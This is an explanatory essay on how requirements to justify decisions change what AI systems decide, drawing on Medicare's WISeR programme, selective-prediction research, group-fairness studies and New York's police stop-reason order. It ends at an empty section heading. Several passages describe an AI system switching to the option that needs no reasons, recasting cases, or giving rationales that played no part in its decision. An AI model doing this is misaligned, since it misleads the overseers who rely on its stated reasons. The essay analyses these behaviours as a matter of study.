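# How mandatory justification requirements change which decisions an AI system makes

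## What does it mean to require a justification from an AI system?

A justification requirement is a rule that a decision is accepted only if it comes with reasons that pass a check. People have long worked under such rules. Judges write opinions, and grant reviewers explain why they reject a proposal. Organisations now apply these rules to AI systems that screen insurance claims, remove posts or answer medical questions. The rules are meant to stop bad decisions, but they might also change which decisions a system makes and where it goes wrong, because acceptable reasons are easier to produce in some cases than in others.

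One example is WISeR, a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who want Medicare to pay for certain procedures, such as epidural injections for back pain, must either ask a private company for approval in advance or let the company review the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays. The companies use AI alongside clinicians. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets the programme's rules.

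CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires more justification for refusing a request than for approving one. An approval letter needs a tracking number and billing instructions. If a company wants to refuse because the treatment fails Medicare's coverage criteria, a clinical reviewer must first confirm the failure, and the letter must include a "detailed explanation" and directions for trying again. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a payment. The justification requirement therefore acts as a check on their financial incentive to refuse.

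### The parts of a requirement

A rule that requires an AI system to justify its decisions has to specify what form of reason is acceptable, who or what checks the reason, and what happens when no reason passes.

A justification can be a letter in ordinary words, a passage quoted from a document, or a formal proof that a program verifies line by line. A strict form does not guarantee a good reason. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, sort passages from the terms and conditions of 31 online services into regulatory categories. It had to give a verbatim quotation and a short summary of its reasoning for every match. One of the three then read 75 of the passages without seeing the model's labels. In 23 of the 60 passages where the model had found at least one category, the human reader found none. This was a single reader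 with no formal legal training, and the study cannot establish whether the model, the reader or the vague categories were at fault. The model had still given a quotation for every match, so a person needs to check whether the quotation supports the conclusion.

The checker is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects a justification. In Medicare, a clinical reviewer checks the justification before the decision letter goes out, the doctor can ask to discuss the case with a specialist, and an appeal body can review the decision afterwards. A checker can also do little actual checking. In March 2026, according to Hanson, CMS wrote to Virtix Health, which handles Washington State, about blank or incomplete decision letters.

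When no reason passes, the system abstains (gives no decision) and a fallback settles the case. The fallback can be a person, another model or a default outcome, and designers choose it, sometimes without much thought. Under WISeR, if a company asks a doctor for the records behind a claim and none arrive within 45 days, Medicare's regional contractor denies the claim. Another designer could have sent these claims to a physician or paid them.

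### Why demand reasons at all?

Some philosophers think accuracy is enough to justify using an AI system. They argue that preferring an explainable but less accurate system in medicine would leave some diseases undiagnosed. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) disputes this view. The argument is strong, but Buijsman replies that outcomes also depend on how people use the system. An AI system is rarely the last step in a decision, so its accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they mostly stuck to their first answer.

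Giving people reasons seems to help sometimes. The usual displays, such as a score for how much each input mattered, have done little in most experiments. But in a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easy to check reduced blind reliance and raised overall performance. In another experiment that Buijsman describes, by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

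Besides helping to detect errors, requiring reasons lets a patient who accepts every fact in a refusal dispute the reasoning. It also deters arbitrary refusals, because an official who would like to refuse on a whim has to come up with a reason that others can examine, which takes effort and carries risk. The risk can be financial. CMS withholds payment, and may take money back, for refusals that are later overturned on appeal, though this matters only when somebody appeals. People also arguably deserve reasons as a matter of respect, even when the reasons change nothing.

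Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes no longer works against an opaque system if the system still produces better results once everything around it is taken into account.

### Justification and explanation

"Why did you refuse this claim?" can be a request to show that the refusal was right, or a request to say what brought it about. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the philosophical distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and motivating reasons, which move the agent to do it. In their example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because the transfusion service will test it and he cannot be bothered to see his doctor. His motive fully explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have run the same test without putting anyone else at risk.

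A justification gives normative reasons, while an explanation gives motivating reasons or, for a machine, causes. Babic and colleagues think we should ask AI for justification. They cite American appeals courts, where a judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not ask whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, favors the police. They are critical of software that promises to explain a model after the fact. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple formula around a single decision, such as one applicant's refused loan, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The weights would be different for the next applicant. Babic and colleagues conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

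The courtroom comparison works well for a single case but less well for a system that decides thousands. If a judge's stated reason is rejected on appeal, the judgment is usually overturned, whatever actually moved the judge. But suppose a model refuses claims because they come from certain postcodes and cites a missing scan. The doctor sends the scan and this patient gets the treatment, but the model still counts the postcode against the next claim. Buijsman argues from a similar worry that you need to know why an error happened to stop it from recurring.

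A rationale is the text or evidence that a model offers as the ground for its decision. It matters whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. A checker who sees only the rationale can judge whether it justifies the decision, but will find it much harder to tell whether it is faithful. Babic and colleagues also hold that people should generally write the justifications, so their argument offers little support for having a model write its own.

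### Four ways to respond

Suppose a system leans towards a decision and has no acceptable reason for it. What can happen next?

An AI system can respond to a justification requirement by withholding the decision. This lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a decision, and is meant to lower selective risk, the error rate among those cases. People who write justification requirements usually have this response in mind.

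An AI system that must justify its decisions can switch to an option that is easier to justify. A reviewing model that flags a request as suspect but cannot explain why could approve it, because CMS doesn't require an explanation for approvals. Justification coverage would stay at 100%, and the files would contain no rejected justifications.

An AI system that must justify its decisions can recast a case so that an easier justification applies. The largest example may be the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for every moderation decision in a public database. A platform can base a removal on the law or on its own terms of service. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an analysis of the database by Kaushal and colleagues, found that more than 99.8% of statements relied on the terms. Terms of service are easier to cite than laws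 that differ between member states, and a platform that cites them avoids interpreting the law. Many of the free-text reasons were stock sentences of about 50 characters.

Ranucci and colleagues find that the form's seventeen categories are just as loose. A breach of an age restriction fits both the category for protecting minors and the catch-all for other breaches of the platform's terms, and the form has no rule for choosing between them. The researchers suspect that the form encourages vague reporting. Still, the 99.8% is best read as an upper limit on recasting, because platforms mostly police their own rules anyway, and many of those removals may never have had a legal ground to avoid. Medicare leaves a similar opening. A company may also refuse a request that contains technical errors or is otherwise insufficient, and a missing document is easier to point to than a clinical failing,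 though this is not evidence that any company takes advantage of the rule.

Finally, the system can keep its decision and give reasons that played no part in it. Babic and colleagues admit that decision-makers can produce false justifications, but they expect scrutiny to catch some of them. When scrutiny misses one, the requirement has added paperwork without changing the decision.

These responses are hard to tell apart from a single file, because an approval that a model reached honestly looks the same as one it switched to because of the requirement. Identifying the switch generally means comparing the same cases with and without the requirement.

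### What resists being put into words

All four responses start from a missing reason, but a decision can be good even if the reason for it is missing. Michael Polanyi built *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was recognizing faces. A father can instantly pick out his daughter from two hundred children in the same coat. If asked how, he might mention her brown hair, but he could not explain it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

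Articulability is how easily the grounds for the right decision in a case can be stated in the form that the checker accepts. It therefore depends on the checker as well as the case. A father identifying his child has an easy task if the checker lets him point, but a hopeless one if the checker requires a written description. Among insurance claims, the grounds are easy to state when a claim arrived two days after a deadline, and very hard to state when an experienced assessor distrusts a claim because a dozen small details fit together oddly.

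The paperwork behind a justification can burden patients. CBS News's *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours each quarter for an epidural injection in his spine. After WISeR began, his clinic asked him to make an additional trip, by his account just "to fill out a piece of paper" about how he felt. He has not gone. The case for treating pain rests largely on what the patient feels, and a reviewer can judge that only from what someone has written down.

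Prejudice, like good judgement, can feel like knowing something without being able to say how. An assessor who senses that a claim is wrong may be responding to a dozen odd details or to the claimant's surname, and may not be able to tell which. A justification requirement removes both kinds of decision, so it helps if most of the decisions that people and models cannot defend come from prejudice, and does harm if most come from good judgement. The balance probably varies a great deal between fields.

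### Two claims

The worry about justification requirements combines two claims. The first, selection, is that decisions that pass the requirement come disproportionately from cases that are easy to put into words. The second, error displacement, is that the requirement increases errors in cases that are hard to put into words, counting errors across the whole process, including the fallback's decisions. Selection does not imply displacement, though people often infer one from the other. An example with invented numbers shows why.

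Suppose a model reviews 1,000 claims, and its decisions are easy to explain for 800 of them and hard to explain for the other 200. With no justification requirement, it gets 40 wrong in each group. When the operator requires reasons, the model still decides all the easy claims, with the same 40 errors, but it finds acceptable reasons for only 50 of the hard ones and gets 5 of those wrong. The other 150 go to a fallback, which could be a clinician, who gets 10% of them wrong, or automatic refusal, which is wrong for 40% of them.

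| Arrangement | Errors, easy claims | Errors, hard claims | All errors | Error rate where the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 40 | 40 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Reasons required, clinician as fallback | 40 | 20 | 60 | 5.3% |
| Reasons required, automatic refusal as fallback | 40 | 65 | 105 | 5.3% |

Selection is equally strong in the last two rows, but displacement happens only with the automatic refusal. The model alone would have got 35 of the 150 withheld claims wrong, about 23%, so the requirement does harm if the fallback is wrong more often than that. An operator who publishes only the right-hand column will report the same improvement whether the requirement helps or harms.

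Displacement can also happen without visible selection. A model that switches to the easier option still decides all 1,000 claims, and nothing marks its extra mistakes among the hard ones. The requirement to give reasons might instead make a model examine the hard claims more carefully and get more of them right, in which case both arguments would be wrong. Testing this requires counting errors on the same hard claims with and without the requirement, and tracking withheld claims through to whoever finally decides them.

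## Which decisions survive when unjustified ones are withheld?

A justification requirement is easiest to analyse when unjustified decisions are withheld, because the model's decisions stay the same and the check only sorts them into those that take effect and those that go to the fallback. This kind of sorting is called selective prediction, and researchers have studied it since the 1950s. They usually sort by the model's confidence, but much of what they found also applies to sorting by reasons, whether the check is a person reading a letter, a test of whether a quotation supports an answer, or a program verifying a proof.

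### When should a model abstain?

Suppose a model gives each decision a confidence score, and an operator accepts only decisions that score above a threshold. With the threshold at zero, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers selective risk as well. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The curve drops steeply as coverage falls if the score is good, but stays flat if the score is unrelated to correctness, since discarding cases at random doesn't change the error rate.

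C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to choose the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions. Suppose an error costs L and an abstention costs A. If the model has probability r of being wrong about a case, giving its decision has an expected cost of r × L. The total cost is the sum over all cases, so the operator minimises it by choosing the cheaper option in each one. The model should therefore abstain when r × L is greater than A, which means when r is greater than A/L. If a wrong decision costs €1,000 and a manual review costs €200, the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%.

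Many operators can't say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. They might instead want the highest coverage that keeps selective risk under some target, or the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same strategy is optimal for all of these goals, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and accept those below a cut-off. Only the cut-off differs. The score used for ranking therefore doesn't need to be an accurate probability, as long as it puts the cases in the right order.

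Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of a hypothetical one that accepts all of its correct decisions before any wrong ones. With that ordering, a model that is right in 92% of cases could accept up to 92% of them without making an error. Part of the shortfall comes from noisy data or a weak model. Another part, which they call ranking error, is the accuracy lost purely by accepting the wrong cases. Recalibrating the confidence scores, so that decisions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, does little to reduce ranking error because it changes the scores but mostly keeps their order.

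### Replacing confidence with reasons

A justification requirement replaces the threshold with a pass-or-fail check. Losing the finer detail of a score does not in itself make decisions worse. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error. With these penalties, the rule accepts any label with a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A check that passed exactly the decisions with less than a 20% chance of error would therefore work as well as perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

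The trouble is that having acceptable reasons is not the same as being right. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

selective risk = overall error rate × (share of wrong decisions that pass ÷ share of all decisions that pass)

Selective risk falls only if wrong decisions pass less often than decisions in general. If a model can write an acceptable rationale for a wrong decision as easily as for a right one, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the requirement withholds decisions without lowering the error rate among the rest.

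*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations in which one language model answered a question and defended its answer, while a second model accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest part of the defence. An answer passed if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checked them. Of the answers that passed, 93.5% were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest.

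The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku passed 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones. An operator who kept only the answers that passed would have been right about 15% of the time, while 22% of the discarded answers were right. The difference could be chance, so the check seems to have been worthless on this test. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 74% of right initial answers and 37% of wrong ones on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak checker may challenge only the claims it partly understands. All these models have since been superseded, but the pattern is worrying for justification requirements because a check that works well on easier material may fail where the operator most needs it.

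Requiring more reasons can block sound decisions as well as unsound ones. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, each extra check is another chance to catch a false claim but also another chance to reject a true one. A modest difference in how easily a decision's grounds can be stated can therefore make a large difference in how often it survives. Suppose a sound decision has to pass five independent checks. If its grounds are easy to state and it passes each check with probability 0.99, it survives 95% of the time. If they are harder to state and the probability is 0.8, it survives only 33% of the time.

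### A worked example

The earlier example with 1,000 claims assumed that every easy claim passed. A real check would also stop some easy claims, and the model may well be worse at the hard ones. The following numbers, also invented, account for both.

| | Easy to articulate | Hard to articulate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors with no requirement | 35 (5%) | 45 (15%) | 80 (8%) |
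| Decisions that pass the check | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| Errors among them | 12 (2%) | 6 (10%) | 18 (2.7%) |
| Decisions withheld | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Model's errors among them | 23 (23%) | 39 (16%) | 62 (18.2%) |
| Final errors if the fallback is wrong 50% of the time | 62 (9%) | 126 (42%) | 188 (18.8%) |
| Final errors if the fallback is wrong 10% of the time | 22 (3%) | 30 (10%) | 52 (5.2%) |

Selective risk falls from 8% to 2.7%, but about two-fifths of that fall comes from deciding an easier mix of cases rather than from catching errors. If the check had picked 600 easy and 60 hard decisions at random, selective risk would still have fallen to 5.9%, because easy cases contain fewer errors.

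Hard cases make up 30% of the total but 71% of those withheld, so their outcomes depend mostly on what replaces a withheld decision. If the replacement is a default outcome that is wrong half the time, total errors rise from 80 to 188, and the error rate on hard cases rises from 15% to 42%. If a person who errs 10% of the time decides instead, total errors fall to 52, and the error rate on hard cases also falls.

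As in the earlier example, withholding reduces errors only if the fallback's error rate on the withheld cases is lower than the model's own, which here is 62 out of 340, or 18.2%. This is Chow's rule applied to a batch of cases, with the fallback's chance of error as the threshold for abstaining.

The break-even point for the hard cases alone is lower, at 39 out of 240, or about 16%. With a fallback that errs 17% of the time, total errors fall from 80 to about 76, while errors on hard cases rise from 45 to about 47. A justification requirement can therefore increase errors on hard cases even when it reduces errors overall.

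A missing reason is also stronger evidence of error in easy cases than in hard ones. Failing the check raises the chance that the model is wrong from 5% to 23% in easy cases, but only from 15% to 16% in hard cases, where most sound decisions fail too. If the fallback errs 20% of the time, requiring reasons in every case leads to 86 errors, while requiring them only in easy cases leads to 77. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion about confidence scores. When the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal, and separate thresholds for different classes of case do better.

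The example assumes the fallback is equally good at easy and hard cases. An experienced clinician might do better than average on hard ones, because she can act on things she notices but can't describe. She would lose some of that advantage if she too had to justify her decision in writing, as WISeR's clinical reviewers must when they refuse a request.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

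*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provided the first systematic evidence that abstention can leave some groups further behind. The researchers sorted decisions by confidence. They chose five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue, and split each dataset into groups by the right answer and the cue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue |
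|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in an X-ray | A support device, such as a chest tube |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words |

Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

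In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often didn't see the same improvement. On CelebA, that group's accuracy fell steadily, because the more confident the model was about the group's photos, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% when the model answered every example to 75% when it answered half, but the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

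Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical system that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but abstained without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining on low-confidence cases removes the middle of the margin distribution and leaves both tails. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 1, the model gets 84% of the group right. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it gets 50% of the group right and about 2% wrong, so accuracy on the cases it decides rises to 96%. If the curve is centred on −0.25 instead, accuracy starts at 40%. With the same threshold, the model gets 11% of the group right and 23%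 wrong, so accuracy falls to 32%.

Jones and colleagues prove that for any symmetric distribution that meets a technical condition, as bell curves do, a group's accuracy keeps rising with the threshold if it starts at 50% or above, and keeps falling if it starts below. Accuracy can change less predictably when the distribution is lopsided, which may explain the mixed results.

Abstention worked better when the models were equally accurate across groups at full coverage. Jones and colleagues trained the models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. This training method needs group labels, which an operator may not have. For justification requirements, the result suggests improving the model on hard-to-articulate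 cases before adding a check, rather than relying on the check to make up for the model's weakness there.

This is not yet evidence of error displacement, because withholding a decision cannot create a new model error. Even on CelebA, the model made fewer total errors on the worst group as it abstained more, although a larger share of its remaining decisions on that group were wrong. Jones and colleagues left to later work the downsides of abstaining and the fairness of abstaining more on some groups.

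### Who goes unanswered?

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) kept models' decisions fixed and changed the filter that withholds some of them, which is close to what a justification requirement does. It tested three models that label pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. One confidence score was the gap between the two best-matching labels, and another was the strength of the best match alone. The threshold was set so that the models answered about 80% of pictures in the Waterbirds dataset. With the gap score, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. The strength score reduced that difference to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

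The same switch was not worth making on NICO++, a collection of photos of objects in different settings. It raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it did no better than adding random noise to the original score. Noise is a useful comparison for any filter because accepting decisions partly at random also evens out coverage.

Sahoo and colleagues also prove that groups receive equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. Whether a decision passes a justification check almost certainly depends on how easy its justification is to state, so some selection is close to guaranteed. How much displacement comes with it is an open question.

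A confidence threshold can also withhold a language model's correct answers more often in other languages than in English. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial services that return a probability for each possible answer. A request went to a person unless the top answer had a probability of at least 0.9. One OpenAI model correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply. Among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

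Translating the requests into English before classifying them reduced that difference to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, although it changed only the form of the requests and not what the users wanted. Whether a system can state a reason also depends on the form the reason must take, so an operator may be able to raise coverage of hard cases by accepting more kinds of reason. However, when Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average language, and translation did not remove this lead.

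Keeping error rates low for every group can require withholding many more answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, examined a standard statistical method that sets a threshold for accepting answers, to keep the error rate among them below a chosen limit. The guarantee applies to all questions taken together, and when the mix of questions shifted, at least one group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated these violations for two small language models on school science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the models either abstained on everything or still slightly exceeded the limit. When hard cases get hardly any answers, their outcomes again depend on the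 fallback.

Other recent work tries to find better ways to choose which cases to withhold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) includes an income-prediction task. When the model abstained only on uncertain cases, its false negative rate (the share of actual positives it missed) differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. When it also withheld predictions that looked likely to be unfair, the largest gap between groups fell to 20 points. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models directly on the area under the risk-coverage curve and get a better trade-off than other training methods. But that area is an average over all cases, so a model can improve it while neglecting a small group.

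A model's decision to abstain can be a poor guide to whether its answer would have been wrong. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to the possible answers sharply increased abstention in every model tested. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. If a model says it has no adequate justification, it may likewise be doing so because the prompt invited that response.

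### Why displacement is hard to see

As the earlier example showed, the error rate on accepted cases can't reveal displacement. In the study of 51 languages, no more than 8.2% of the automatic replies were wrong in any language. An operator looking only at those error rates would have had little reason to worry about Swahili speakers. Yao and colleagues give a simple formula for what is missing:

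share of cases decided correctly but withheld = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective risk)

In the worked example, the check discarded a correct decision in 11% of easy cases and 67% of hard ones. An operator can calculate these percentages only by knowing how accurate the model would have been on the withheld cases, which is often impossible to observe.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions: nobody can find out whether a defendant would turn up for trial unless the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. Medicare faces the same problem when it refuses to pay for an injection and the patient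 goes without it.

Missing outcomes can leave the final error rate very uncertain. Suppose the operator in the worked example knows the errors among accepted decisions but nothing about the other 240 hard cases. The final error rate on hard cases could be anywhere from 2%, if the fallback got all 240 right, to 82%, if it got them all wrong. Statistical adjustment can narrow the range if the operator has recorded everything that influenced the decisions, but unrecorded information is especially likely to matter in hard-to-articulate cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases where a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may have seen something that the data leave out. For such cases, it offers only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

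Some fields have found substitutes for the missing outcomes. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, uses rejected loan applicants' repayment of their other debts. This works because more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. After a cardiac arrest, a patient's treatment can prevent anyone from observing whether the patient would have recovered, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks specialists to estimate what would have happened. Their answers are informed guesses, but without them an evaluation would have to leave out the patients whose outcomes are most uncertain.

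Measuring displacement also requires a way to tell which cases are hard to articulate that doesn't depend on the check. If researchers label a case hard because its justification failed, every withheld case is hard by definition, and finding that hard cases go unanswered shows nothing. The model's error rate is a poor measure too, because a long calculation can be hard to get right but easy to justify, while recognising a face is easy to get right but hard to justify. A better method is to give several raters the case and the right decision, without the model's rationale or the result of the check, and ask them to write a justification in the form the checker accepts. The more raters who fail, the harder the case is to articulate.

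### A trial that waives the requirement

The most direct way to learn what a filter excludes is to switch it off for a random sample, as lenders have occasionally done. Kreditech, a German company, received 59,593 applications for small loans and granted 1,967 of them without scoring the applicants, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants whom the scoring had accepted. Kreditech presumably lost money on some of these loans, but it gained a sample that included people it would normally have turned away.

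A trial of a justification requirement could work the same way. Raters sort the cases by how easily the reasons for a decision can be put into words, and a lottery then assigns each case to one of two arms. In the required arm, the model has to justify its decision, and the fallback decides any case where the justification fails the check. In the waived arm, the model isn't asked for reasons and its decision stands. If the required arm has a higher final error rate on cases where the reasons are hard to put into words, that is evidence of displacement.

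The trial's required size depends on the fallback. If the true error rates on hard cases were 42% and 15%, as with the bad default in the worked example, about 40 hard cases in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the human fallback, the rates would be 10% and 15%, and each arm would need nearly 700 hard cases.

In a less demanding version, the operator requires reasons in every case but lets a random sample of the decisions that fail the requirement take effect anyway. The sample comes only from cases where the requirement makes a difference, such as the 340 withheld in the worked example. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends a similar audit for AI systems that screen their own proposed actions, with a sampling rate that does not depend on the system's scores. Otherwise,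 a system that learns only from the actions it allows may never get evidence that it was wrong to block the others.

A trial in which the model makes every decision under a requirement to give reasons misses any effect of that requirement on the decisions themselves, such as a switch to an easier option. Detecting such effects requires waiving the requirement before the model starts work.

Waiving the justification requirement does not always show whether a decision was correct. A lender that approves a loan finds out whether the borrower repays, but a lender that refuses one does not find out whether the borrower would have repaid. In such cases, a panel of experts has to judge the decisions from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. The panel should be free to call a decision correct without writing down why, or it will undercount correct decisions in the same cases as the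 original check.

It would also be wrong for a patient to lose a treatment because random assignment allowed an unexplained refusal to take effect. Where errors are serious, the operator can run the waived arm silently, recording the model's decision for the panel to judge while the normal process determines the patient's treatment. This works only if the panel can recognise a right decision without seeing its consequences.

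## What happens when only one of the options needs a justification?

Under a one-sided requirement, a decision-maker must give reasons for one option but not for the alternative. WISeR requires reasons only for refusals, and many older rules work the same way. A police officer needs grounds to stop someone but not to let them walk past, and a patent examiner needs grounds to reject an application but not to grant it. The decision-maker can therefore avoid the check by choosing the option that needs no reasons.

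### A threshold model

Suppose a person or a machine has to decide whether to take an action, such as refusing a claim or stopping a suspect. Let p be the probability that acting is right, and t the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. Acting is then worth p − t compared with not acting. If no justification is required, the decider acts whenever p is above t.

Now suppose that acting needs a justification. Producing one costs c, and the checker accepts it with probability j. If the checker rejects it, nothing happens and the decider has still paid the cost. Trying to act is therefore worth

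j × (p − t) − c

and the decider tries only if

p > t + c/j

Here j measures articulability. With t = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the bar for acting rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when the reasons are easy to state (j = 0.9), and to 0.75 when they are hard to state (j = 0.2). A decider who is 70% sure that acting is right will act in the easy case but not in the hard one. If j is below 0.1, the decider won't act even when certain.

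The requirement thus most affects cases where the reasons for acting are hard to articulate, and it always shifts the decision towards the option that needs no reasons. In the hard cases where it changes the decision, acting would have been right between 50% and 75% of the time, so not acting is usually a mistake. As with other switches to an easier option, the switch won't be visible in the files.

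The bar shifts only because justifying is a burden, which can be effort, delay, or the discomfort of knowing that a supervisor will read the reasons. Without that burden, the bar would stay at t however small j was, and the checker would reject more of the hard cases.

In the model, p stays the same while the decider writes. But someone who tries to write down a reason may discover that there isn't one, so a requirement could help in a way the model leaves out.

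### New York's order to explain street stops

American police may briefly detain someone if they can articulate facts that suggest a crime, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* in 1968. In New York, officers used to record each stop on a form made up of tick boxes and short fields. They were also meant to write the details in their notebooks, but didn't have to hand those notes in. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written reasons for each stop and give them to a supervisor after every shift. Lawyers suing the city had asked the court for a similar change only the day before, so officers probably had no warning.

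In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo (2018) used the sudden order as a natural experiment. For about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected an illegal weapon, he calculated the hit rate, the share of stops that found a weapon. If the hit rate jumped on the day of the order while crime and staffing changed only gradually, the order was the likely cause. This design is called an interrupted time series.

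The hit rate had been steady at around 3.5% for years, then rose immediately by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how Mummolo modelled the trend. It rose because officers made fewer fruitless stops, not because they found more weapons. For example, if 200 stops produce seven weapons, the hit rate is 3.5%, and if officers skip 100 stops that would have found nothing, it doubles to 7%. Mummolo's eight estimates of the drop in weapon stops ranged from 31 to 121 a day, though the three smallest were too imprecise to rule out no drop.

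Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors had eased their demands for them, but the hit rate had barely moved, so making fewer stops was not enough by itself to raise it. After the order, officers seem to have dropped the weakest stops in particular. Several of the six officers Mummolo interviewed described this change. One said that colleagues now stayed out of things they would have got involved in a few years earlier.

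This fits the model, but it doesn't show that the lost stops were the hard-to-explain ones, because the data don't measure how easily an officer could have explained a stop. It is also unknown whether the people officers no longer stopped were carrying weapons. The best available substitute is the number of weapons found each day, which didn't change detectably. Mummolo's simplest estimate is compatible with anything from about one fewer weapon a day to two more, and his other estimates are less precise. If officers had been finding many weapons by acting on hunches they couldn't explain, the drop should have been visible, but a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

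In the following years, the number of weapons found fell to low levels. A new mayor, a new police commissioner and the city's defeat in court could all explain the drop, but Mummolo can't rule out a delayed effect of the order. He found no rise in homicides. He found some evidence that the hit rate improved more for white suspects and in whiter neighbourhoods, and no evidence that the order closed the existing racial gap.

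The order required officers to take more care over their reasons, and at the same time supervisors began to see those reasons. The interviews suggest that the supervision mattered more.

### Stops that never became stops

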